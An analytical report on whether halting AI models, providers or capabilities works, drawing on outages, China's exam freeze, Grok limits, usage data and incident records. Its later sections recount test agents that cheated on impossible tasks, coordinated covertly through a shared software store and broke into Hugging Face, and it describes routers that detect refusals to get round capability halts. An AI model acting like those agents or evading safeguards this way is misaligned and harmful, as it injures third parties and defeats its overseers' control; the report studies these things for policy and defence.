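Outages can cut off providers without anyone ordering a shutdown. On November 18, 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries and screens traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. According to Cloudflare, a change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The file exceeded a size limit in the software that reads it, and the software crashed. The outage began at about 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working by 17:06.

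OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with separate models, but a customer who had paid for both as a backup could have lost access to both websites. A list of providers doesn't show this shared dependence, so anyone choosing a fallback needs to know which companies carry its traffic and whose data centers it runs in, as well as who trained it.

Users who leave a failed service can also overload the next one. On June 4, 2024, ChatGPT went down for several hours, and Claude and Perplexity, an AI search service, had problems the same morning. The technology site TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have swamped the other two, but a common fault was also possible, and nobody published traffic figures to settle it. If overload was the cause, limited capacity kept *d* down for a few hours, but the rivals' existing customers lost service too.

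### China's exam freeze

In June 2025, several rival Chinese AI companies stopped their chatbots from answering questions from photos of test papers during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. More than 13 million students had registered for it. Bloomberg reported that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours from June 7 to 10. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photos, but refused to answer questions about pictures of test papers.

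The second approach was narrower, so somebody who wanted to identify a plant could still use Qwen, but not Kimi. Unlike a blanket suspension, this approach depended on the software recognising an exam paper.

The companies made no joint announcement, and it isn't publicly known whether officials asked for the freeze. Either way, a student whose usual app refused would probably have been refused by the next one too. ChatGPT was already inaccessible in China without a VPN. Students could still type out a question, which is slow and works poorly for diagrams, or run an open-weight image-reading model on a private computer.

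How well a block works depends heavily on how many companies take part. Suppose four apps each handle a quarter of the photographed questions. If one app blocks them and 90 percent of its users move to the other three, the total falls by only 2.5 percent. If three apps block them and 90 percent of their users move to the fourth, it falls by 7.5 percent. If all four block them and 20 percent of users find another way, it falls by 80 percent. Almost all of the benefit comes when the last company joins, but that company also has the most to gain by staying out.

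The exam was an unusually easy case for a shutdown. Everyone knew the dates years ahead, and a student who needed a week to set up another tool would miss the exam, while the hospital intruders can wait that long. Restricting photo questions for a few days also disrupted other users little, whereas a ban on finding software flaws would disrupt them more.

How much cheating the freeze prevented is unknown. Phones are already banned in exam halls and staff search students for them, so few candidates may have been able to photograph a question. The companies showed that rivals can restrict the same ability at the same time and restore it afterwards. By contrast, the American powers described earlier would apply to one company at a time.

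### Grok's image editing

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate and edit images through Grok's replies. On January 14, the company said it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

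No single authority ordered the worldwide restriction. Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked all of Grok to stop this one capability. X restricted only part of the capability and left the rest of Grok running. The restriction did not at first cover all of the company's products. Reporters who tested the separate Grok app and website after the announcement could still get some sexualised images of real people.

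It did not affect other companies' tools. Websites and apps that "undress" people in photographs existed long before Grok offered the feature, and open-weight image models can do the same on a home computer.

Even so, some of this activity probably stopped rather than moving to other tools. Grok had made it free and nearly effortless, and it posted the result in public, underneath the victim's photograph. Some of the people who typed a request as a joke would not look for a specialised app. Images made elsewhere would also often reach fewer people who knew the victim. In a hypothetical case where 30 percent of users moved to another tool and the images they made there did half as much harm, the restriction would remove 85 percent of the harm. A halt on one product can achieve a lot when the product's convenience caused much of the misuse, but it would do far less against someone determined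 to humiliate a particular person.

| Case | Unit | Who decided | What stayed available | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban, 2026 | A provider, for one buyer | US Defense Secretary | Claude for other customers; rival models | ChatGPT, Grok and other models |
| Italian block, 2023 | One product in one country | Data protection authority | GitHub Copilot; ChatGPT through a VPN | Not measured |
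| Cloudflare failure, 2025 | Several providers' websites | Nobody | Services that didn't rely on Cloudflare | Not measured |
| Chinese exam freeze, 2025 | One capability at several providers | The companies, possibly at officials' request | Typed questions; downloaded models | Probably little in four days |
| Grok limits, 2026 | One capability at one provider | X, under pressure from several governments | Other image tools | Not measured |

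In the exam freeze, the suppliers closed off most substitutes by acting together. The Pentagon, as the buyer, could decide which models its staff moved to. Italy's regulator and X had neither advantage, and could not stop people from using a VPN or another company's tool.

### Can acting without supervision be switched off?

Many of the worst fears about AI concern agents that act for hours without anyone checking them. An official might therefore want a freeze like the one in China, in which every provider's models can still answer questions but can't act on their own.

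Answering a photographed question takes one request to the provider's servers, and a filter can recognise that request, much as the classifier added to Fable 5 recognises Amazon's technique. An agent's unsupervised action is spread across a long series of requests. The model receives much the same requests whether a person reads and approves every step or the program approves everything automatically. The difference is a setting in the program that the model's provider may be unable to see.

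A provider could switch off its own agent products, which would stop agents for people who use those products. It could also disable the API feature that lets a model call outside tools, but developers can get around this by asking the model to write commands as ordinary text and having their own program extract them. If the provider required a message from a person after every ten steps, the program could send a fake one. The cruder measures would also stop agents that people supervise properly.

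Makers of agent programs could remove the automatic approval setting, which would affect users who install the update. But anyone can restore the setting in an open-source program, and the hospital intruders wrote or chose their own agent program.

The third place to act is the account or system the agent uses. A business can refuse to let any agent send a payment or delete a file until an employee confirms it, whichever model the agent runs on. A website can also try to keep agents out. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent in Perplexity's web browser that shopped on customers' behalf, and in March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. An appeals court temporarily suspended that order within days. The case comes closer than most to a halt on autonomous action, but the order covered only Perplexity's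 agent on Amazon's site, and the agent could still shop elsewhere.

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform is an example of providing AI models without much autonomy. It gives staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. One official told Vincent that the platform had no API access and couldn't work inside an email inbox, and that the official couldn't build agents on it. The official estimated that a paid Claude account at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The limits on the platform may not have applied to everyone, since a Navy photograph from July shows its staff teaching sailors to build AI agents. This wasn't a halt, because the department had never given this official those abilities. But it does suggest that an organisation can keep the models and withhold the permissions, though its staff will notice the limits.

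No government or group of rival companies appears to have frozen autonomous action across providers in 2026. Such a freeze might reach further than the technical obstacles imply, because nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If those three companies disabled tool use on the same day, most ordinary business agents would stop, at least until their makers found a workaround. Agents running on open-weight models would continue.

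The hospitals could do more to protect themselves by limiting permissions. If their systems required a member of staff to confirm every new administrator account and every bulk export of patient records on a separate device, the intruders' agent would have to wait for a person before doing either, even if its model kept running. This would fail if the intruders had already taken over the confirmation system, and busy staff may approve requests without checking them. But a hospital can introduce the rule without knowing which model the intruders use or getting any AI company to agree.

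## Usage data: how readily people and software change models

Shutdowns have been rare, but developers choose between AI models every day, and records of those choices give some idea of how interchangeable the models are. Most of the public data comes from OpenRouter, the routing service that supplied the traffic figures for June 2026. Its models all accept requests in much the same format, so a developer can often switch models by changing one name in a program.

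### What happens when prices change

Lisk's *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), a thesis at New York University's Stern School of Business, estimates which models developers treat as substitutes. Lisk collected usage and prices from OpenRouter's public pages for the 27 weeks from August 24, 2025 to February 22, 2026. The data cover 53 models from 11 providers.

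Economists often judge whether two products are substitutes by how sales of one respond when the price of the other changes. This is difficult with AI models because their prices rarely change after launch. Only about 0.02 percent of the price variation in Lisk's data came from a model's own price changing over time. Lisk therefore combined each provider's models into broader products, labelled flagship, balanced and value. A product's average price changes when the provider adds a model or customers shift between models within it. With 20 of these products, the usable share of price variation rose to about 23 percent.

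The simplest demand model, a *logit*, uses the earlier rule of thumb that a product's lost users divide among the alternatives by market share. Lisk used a *nested logit*, which sorts products into groups and allows people to prefer another product from the same group. Open-weight models formed one group and closed models the other. The equation is:

ln(*s*/*s*₀) = α ln(*p*) + σ ln(*s*ᵍ) + other factors

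Here *s* is the product's share of the whole market, *s*₀ is the share of people who use nothing on OpenRouter, *p* is the price and *s*ᵍ is the product's share of its own group. The other factors include a public quality rating. The number α measures how strongly price puts people off. The number σ measures how much the groups matter. When σ is 0, they make no difference, and when it is close to 1, nearly everyone who leaves a product picks another from the same group. Lisk estimated σ at 0.78.

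Price and popularity influence each other, which could distort these estimates. To reduce this distortion, Lisk predicted each product's price and group share from the number and quality of competing products, assuming that these affect demand only through price and group share.

Among the ten most used products, a 10 percent price rise for one product raised the use of another in the same group by about 1.3 percent on average, and the use of a product in the other group by less than 0.1 percent. Lisk puts the ratio between the two effects at 14.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 10 to 49, but reports 13.4 in the thesis's robustness tables for what should be the same estimate. A 2025 working paper by Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, which Lisk cites, also found that developers don't treat all AI models as interchangeable.

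### From a price rise to a removal

Lisk's equation implies what would happen if a product disappeared, although Lisk doesn't calculate it. The table shows where the lost use would go if a closed product with 20 percent of OpenRouter's traffic were switched off. It assumes that open-weight models have 21 percent of the traffic, as they did in Lisk's estimation sample.

| What disappears | Assumption | To other closed models | To open-weight models | Off OpenRouter |
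|---|---|---|---|---|
| One closed product | Users spread by market share | 33% | 12% | 56% |
| One closed product | Lisk's main estimate | 85% | 3% | 13% |
| One closed product | Lisk's estimate with a smaller outside market | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| All closed products | Lisk's main estimate | None left | 18% | 82% |
| All closed products | Lisk's estimate with a smaller outside market | None left | 30% | 70% |

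If these figures are roughly right, most users of a single halted closed product would move to rivals that an official could also order to stop, and few would move to open-weight models. The diversion ratio to everything else on OpenRouter would be nearly 0.9, about as high as in the bad case calculated earlier.

The figures for a class halt are much less reliable. OpenRouter's records don't show how many people could use its models but don't, so Lisk had to assume a number. The main estimate assumes that half the market is outside OpenRouter, and the alternative in the table assumes a third. That choice barely affects the result for one product, but it moves the open-weight share after a class halt from 18 to 30 percent. When Lisk assumed that two thirds of the market was outside, σ came out above 1, which makes no sense in this kind of model.

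"Off OpenRouter" also includes both developers who give up on AI and those who open an account with another provider, so the true diversion ratio could be higher than 0.9. Conlon and Mortimer found that in the car market, how buyers respond to a price change is a poor guide to how they respond to a removal, and the same problem applies here.

Lisk's products don't match the units of shutdown either. Each product groups a provider's models by price range, so, like the June traffic figures, it doesn't show moves from a provider's newest flagship to its previous one.

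### Growth without switching

Open-weight models have gained share on OpenRouter faster than Lisk's estimates might suggest. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens and found that open-weight models had reached about a third of the traffic by late 2025. The weekly share of Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. By June 2026, according to Tunguz's count, open-weight models overall had more than two thirds of the traffic.

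These gains don't necessarily contradict Lisk, because open-weight models can gain share without anyone leaving closed ones. If closed models grow from 80 units of traffic to 160 and open-weight models from 20 to 100, the open-weight share rises from 20 to 38 percent even if nobody switches. This could have happened in Lisk's data, where total traffic tripled in six months. But some developers probably did switch, attracted by better models rather than lower prices, and Lisk's method would largely fail to count them. The data also end in February 2026, before much of the open-weight growth. An official who relied on the 3 percent figure today could badly underestimate the move to models that nobody can withdraw.

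Aubakirova and colleagues found that use surged when companies released strong open-weight models, and that the gains lasted beyond the first weeks. They take this as a sign that developers were using the new models for real work. In late 2024 two DeepSeek models had more than half of all open-weight traffic, but a year later no single model had more than about a quarter. The researchers attribute such quick changes to "low switching friction".

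### Early users who stay

The same study found that some users hardly switch at all. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by when they started using a model and found that certain early groups kept using it far longer than people who arrived later. They call this the Cinderella "Glass Slipper" effect. Their explanation is that a new model is sometimes the first to do a job a user needs done, so that user has little reason to look elsewhere.

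Other explanations are possible. People who try a model in its first weeks may be more committed users of AI, and would perhaps have stayed with any model they started with. Or they may have built so much around the model that leaving would be a nuisance, even though a rival could do the job just as well.

If no other model can do the job, a halt stops the work until the halt ends or a rival catches up. If users stay only because switching is a nuisance, they will switch once they have to, and the halt will be less effective than a high retention rate suggested. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using records of who stayed with a model while it was available. They could learn more by following the same early users after a provider retires the model, since routine retirements happen often and harm nobody.

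Both studies use data from one service, OpenRouter, so they don't confirm each other as separate data would. OpenRouter staff also co-wrote *State of AI* with people from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *State of AI* calls the platform representative of large-scale use, but it also reports that creative roleplay is unusually popular there, alongside coding. Usage would look quite different at a hospital that uses models for transcription, for example.

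### When software switches by itself

A program can change models without anyone deciding to. Suppose a hospital's transcription program uses a *router*, software that passes each request to one of several models. The hospital's programmers have set it to try Claude Fable 5.2 first, then Claude Opus 5.5, then GPT-6.2 Astra. If the government orders Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.2, the router can send requests to Opus 5.5 instead.

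1. A doctor finishes a consultation, and the program sends the recording's text to the router with instructions to write a clinical note.
2. The router forwards the request to Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's server returns an error because the model is unavailable.
3. The router sends the same text and instructions to Opus 5.5, which writes the note.
4. The program puts the note into the patient's record.

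The doctor may wait a few seconds longer. The reply may include the name of the model that wrote the note, but nobody at the hospital will know the model changed unless the program records or displays that name. If Opus 5.5 gets a dose wrong, investigators may blame Fable 5.2, even though it was withdrawn before the note was written.

The router's next step depends on what the government shuts down. If the government shuts down Anthropic as a provider, both Claude models return errors and the router sends the request to Astra. If it shuts down a whole class that includes all three models, the router has none left to try and the doctor gets an error message.

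In a capability halt, the model stays available but declines certain requests, usually in an ordinary written reply. A simple router treats that reply as a success, so it doesn't try the next model. Intruders can write a router that detects refusals and passes the request on, so the failure to switch mainly affects people who weren't trying to get round restrictions.

Automatic fallback also removes most of the delay that made a short halt useful in the earlier calculations, because a router can switch intruders to another model in seconds. Many programs may have the same second choice, so a halt could send a surge of requests to one company within a minute. If that company's servers can't handle the load, they return errors too, and the requests move on to the third model on each program's list.

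Customers don't always choose the replacement model. In June 2026, Anthropic sent some Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8. TIMEWELL, a Japanese AI consulting company, objects to how Anthropic did this, arguing that a customer who pays for one model and gets another has a procurement problem even if the reason was safety. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that unofficial resellers may also send requests for an expensive model to a cheaper, inferior one.

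### Hidden dependence

A halt can also stop more than the official expects, because a product may depend on another company's model without its users knowing. In the clearest allegation of this kind, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) says that Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's.

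In one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests, most of them to its Opus models. They came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day each, so no single account would have stood out by its volume. Anthropic says Moonshot also saved some of the exchanges and used them to train its own models.

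The report similarly alleges that DeepSeek identified customers who were using its models through coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and forwarded selected customers' requests to Opus. Xiaomi, a third Chinese company in the report, allegedly replayed its users' conversations through Claude for training but answered the users with its own model. Halting Claude would therefore have interrupted Xiaomi's training without affecting the answers its customers received.

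Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the forwarding, and DeepSeek didn't reply to an enquiry outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Moonshot had answered an earlier accusation about training, and TIMEWELL notes that it denied distillation in July. That month Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that Moonshot had drawn on Fable in developing Kimi K3. Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a leading model in 15 days would be a world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

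Xia's reply doesn't address the September allegation, because forwarding a request requires no training. Xia also dates Fable's release from its return to the market, although the model had already been on sale for three days in June.

China's commerce ministry called American officials' claims of large-scale distillation baseless, according to 财新网's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). But China's internet regulator is investigating whether Moonshot and DeepSeek sent sensitive user data to Claude, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. An investigation suggests that the regulator considers the allegation plausible, but doesn't show that it is true.

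Anthropic is well placed to count requests on its own servers. Linking thousands of disguised accounts to a particular competitor is harder, and outsiders can't check that step from the report's totals. The report is also inconsistent about whether users knew of the forwarding. Anthropic writes that they had no knowledge of it, but later that it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified its customers.

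If the allegation is true, it complicates a halt. Suppose Anthropic closes the hospital intruders' account and they move to a rival product that forwards a fifth of its requests to Claude. A fifth of their requests would then reach Claude again, and Anthropic would see only an unfamiliar account in Singapore. Something like this may already have happened by accident. Anthropic believes that one person whose requests reached Claude through Kimi was affiliated with the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance footage of a single individual.

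Shutting down all of Anthropic would cut off the forwarded requests too. Moonshot could presumably answer them with Kimi, so its service would probably keep running but answer some questions less well. A company with no model of its own would have no fallback. Nobody outside Moonshot knows what share of Kimi's traffic was forwarded, so the effect on its customers could have been anything from trivial to serious.

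Forwarding could also mislead people who compare models. As 林 points out, anyone judging Kimi's abilities first has to confirm which model answered. A test through the company's online service might partly measure Claude, whereas a test of the downloaded weights measures only Kimi. If some published scores came from forwarded requests, open-weight models would be further behind than they appear. Anthropic doesn't allege that this happened with any benchmark.

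### Who can switch quickly

Other cases in the same report suggest that people who want to misuse a model switch readily. Anthropic says that researchers at Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards weaker. Alibaba allegedly had two pools of fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 in one pool, the traffic soon moved to the other.

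A narrow halt backfires when users respond as Zhipu allegedly did. The researchers chose their replacements because these had weaker protection. One was an older product from the company whose newer model had just stopped them.

A hospital has much more to do before it can change models. Changing the model's name in the program may take a minute, but Lisk notes that developers also tune their instructions, tools and other software to a particular provider, which makes it harder to leave. A careful hospital would then test the new model on its own kinds of notes, have clinicians check the errors, agree terms for patient data and get approval from whoever is responsible for safety. A bank that uses a model to screen payments would need to measure how many frauds the new one misses and how many honest customers it blocks. The Pentagon, as described earlier, needed more than six months to move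 most of its classified work off Claude.

The OpenRouter studies don't separate customers such as hospitals and banks from hobbyists, so they don't show how long such customers take to switch models. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that regulated and business users particularly depend on closed models. If so, the customers who are slowest to switch also tend to use the models that an official can most easily turn off.

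Suppose a hospital needs 60 days to approve another model and the intruders need ten minutes to switch. A 30-day halt would leave the hospital without its transcription service for the whole month but interrupt the intruders for only ten minutes. The average diversion ratio over that month could be reassuringly low even though nearly all of the harmful use had continued on other models.

The hospital can shorten its own delay by testing and approving a second model in advance, and repeating the tests when either model changes. It should also ask the second supplier which companies would process the hospital's requests, as 林 advises businesses choosing an AI service. A backup that forwards requests to Claude without the hospital's knowledge may pass every test and then fail when Claude is switched off.

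## Incident records: how often anything is stopped, and whether anyone knows what to stop

In the hospital case, investigators knew on the first morning which AI model the intruders were using. Real investigators may not know, and an official can't halt a particular model or company without naming it. Records of past incidents give some idea of how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. A July 2026 break-in shows how long it can take to find out whose AI system was involved.

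### Four in five kept running

Perez looked for stops in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and near misses run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer the questions separately for the other 1,400. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

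In 972 of these, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from:

- private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its product (76);
- government agencies (58);
- courts (41);
- platforms or cloud companies that cut the system off (34);
- a technical mechanism inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch (32).

A case without a stop may still have led to an apology, a lawsuit or a later repair. Perez doesn't count withdrawing a system once the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez doesn't count that as a stop, but does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after the fatal crash in 2018. Both responses came after the injury, and both may have prevented another one, so it is hard to see why Perez classifies them differently.

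### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the systems that kept running. In 340 cases, somebody could have but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but required something that was missing. In 506 of those, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make someone else use it. In the remaining 126, the technology was missing.

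COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of a system that nobody had clear authority to stop. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but the courts that heard challenges let its use continue, and no institution was responsible for suspending it. In other cases, the necessary technology was missing. In a 2016 crash, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, and nobody had yet built a system that would have recognised the hazard in time.

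| Incidents | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems with little autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 incidents in two ways. They suggest that a new legal power would help most against fraud, biased scoring or fabricated images, while stopping harmful agents would first require better engineering. But there is little evidence on agents like those the hospital intruders used. Of the 30 agents that nobody had the technology to stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software.

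Agents were also stopped more often than other systems. Of the agents, 32 percent were stopped, compared with 23 percent of the systems that assisted a human and 18 percent of those with little autonomy. The pattern held after Perez allowed for the type of harm. Perez doesn't know whether agents are more dangerous or institutions are just warier of them. Existing regulation may also explain part of the difference. Self-driving cars need permits that an agency can suspend, as California did with Pony.ai in 2021, but no agency issues permits for the program that the hospital intruders wrote.

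### How reliable is the coding?

Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of the incidents. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two coders who each answered "no stop" at random 80 percent of the time would agree about two thirds of the time. On whether a stop had been feasible, the models agreed in only 60 percent of incidents. The distinction between a stop that somebody failed to use and one that nobody had the authority to order was particularly difficult. In the case of COMPAS, for example, a court hearing a challenge arguably had the authority to stop its use but declined to.

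Agreement between the models didn't guarantee a correct answer either. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding in five. Perez had chosen difficult cases, so the error rate for the whole set is probably lower. Still, the five changes show that models from rival companies can make the same mistake.

The finding that legal authority was usually the missing element also depends on one of Perez's rules. The rule treats deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that the victims mainly lack a right to have it removed. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Someone could instead call those cases technical, because platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance. If all 249 were counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80 to 41 percent. The result for agents would barely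 change, since most of their gaps are already technical.

The headline figure, 80 percent without a stop, is more reliable. Perez counted the remaining doubtful cases as stops, and counting them as cases without a stop would raise the figure to about 86 percent.

### The records don't show what was switched off

Perez's data record who or what intervened, but not whether the intervention removed a feature, an account, a product, a model or everything a company offered. The examples vary widely in scope. Microsoft withdrew one chatbot, a Brazilian court stopped facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, and the US aviation regulator grounded every Boeing 737 MAX. The totals don't show whether narrow halts are more common than broad ones, or whether they work better.

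The data also don't show what people used after a stop, so they give no diversion ratio. Researchers could go back to the database and add both questions, but the news reports in it may not contain the answers. An earlier study of the same database, *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), found only 48 incidents with a tagged official response from the organisation allegedly responsible. The editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so the count misses some older responses.

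### An attack by an unknown model

The break-in at Hugging Face happened two months after Perez's version of the database. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards off, and had set up the tests to keep the agents from reaching the internet or one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what the agents did. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

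The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. The company detected the intrusion, repaired the flaw that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It did this without knowing who was attacking. On July 16, it wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents". It thought the model could be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight one.

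Hugging Face's defenses may not have ended the attack by themselves. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped together early on July 12, but couldn't establish why.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network led it to investigate its agents. On July 20 it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies compared their findings and connected the attack to OpenAI four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and a week after the intrusion.

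OpenAI then widened its halt in stages:

| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| July 20 | The hacking test |
| By July 23 | All known work using the family of internal models behind most of the attack |
| July 25 | All training and running of the main model and models derived from it |
| July 29 | Another version from the same family, which it had missed |

OpenAI needed nine days to find every version it wanted to stop, even though it owned the models, the machines and the records, so an outside official would probably need longer.

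It had also passed up an earlier chance. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff linked it to a hacking test in which agents were passing messages through the software store. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

### What could an official have named?

An official who wanted to order a halt on July 16 could only have guessed which model version to name. An unreleased research model, used by only a few OpenAI staff and not on any public list, had carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out a smaller part. An order naming GPT-5.6 Sol would have taken a product from customers, whose version had safeguards that the test version lacked, and left the research model running.

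Naming a provider takes less detail, but officials could have traced the attack to the wrong company. Fortune reports that the agents launched the main attack from a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left unsecured. If officials had shut down the apparent source, they would have harmed another victim of the break-in.

A capability order can be issued without identifying the attacker. But a ban on helping customers find software flaws would not have covered an internal test unless the order said so. Such a ban could also have hampered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. If a stricter ban had covered that model too, the people trying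 to identify the attacker could not have used it.

A class order that included unreleased models could have covered both of OpenAI's models without naming either. It would also have stopped every other company's comparable models because of one company's test.

Halting the right model might still not have been enough. On July 19, a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the software store. Anyone who halts a model also has to remove the passwords, keys and programs it left where another model can find them.

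### Tracing an agent back to its source

Researchers are working on ways to identify an attacker sooner. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, set up decoy services that, for example, make an agent write a short text before giving it the passwords it is trying to get. Models differ in how they write and what details they include, so software can compare the text with samples from known models. This comparison, combined with what the agents said about themselves, picked the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time. When the researchers told agents to hide their identity, the names they gave became unreliable, but their writing still helped identify them.

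If officials relied on this method alone, they would name the wrong model in about one order in ten, even under those test conditions. The decoys also have to be in place before the attack, and the comparison works only for models that researchers have already sampled. Outsiders would have had no samples from OpenAI's unreleased model. If the attacker is running an open-weight model, an official who identifies it correctly still doesn't know whose machine to switch off.

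*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the account instead. The victim sees the attack and the model's provider has the records of who sent requests to the model, but neither can connect the two alone. An authorised investigator would therefore put distinctive text where the agent will read it. The agent would pass the text to its model, and the provider would search its records from that short period for a match. In the hospital case, the provider could then close the intruders' account and leave the model running for everyone else.

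This doesn't work if the attackers run the model on their own machines. The investigator also has to guess the right provider or ask all of them. For a case like Hugging Face's, providers would need to search the records of their internal tests as well as their customers' accounts.

Some agents use several providers. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an agent that published an attack on the blog's author, who didn't know who was running it. The operator later came forward anonymously and said that the agent had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator had kept it running for six days after the attack appeared. If one company had closed the operator's account, the agent would still have had the other companies' models, so the surest place to stop it was the operator's own machine.

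### Incidents that nobody reports

The AI Incident Database contains only what somebody reports publicly. Deepfakes attract attention, but an agent that quietly corrupts a company's files may not. A stop that works before anyone is hurt is also unlikely to make the news, so the database could make stops look rarer than they are. If it captured every system that kept running but only a quarter of those that were stopped, the true share of stops would be about half instead of the recorded fifth. Harms that nobody notices or stops would lower the true share, but their number is unknown.

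OpenAI's report describes an incident that could easily have stayed hidden. On May 26, in work unrelated to the July attack, agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI described this publicly while explaining the later break-in. Official reporting rules may bring more such cases to regulators, but Perez notes that the rules in California, New York and the European Union don't provide for publishing individual reports. A hospital under attack might therefore be unable to find out that another company had already seen the same agent.
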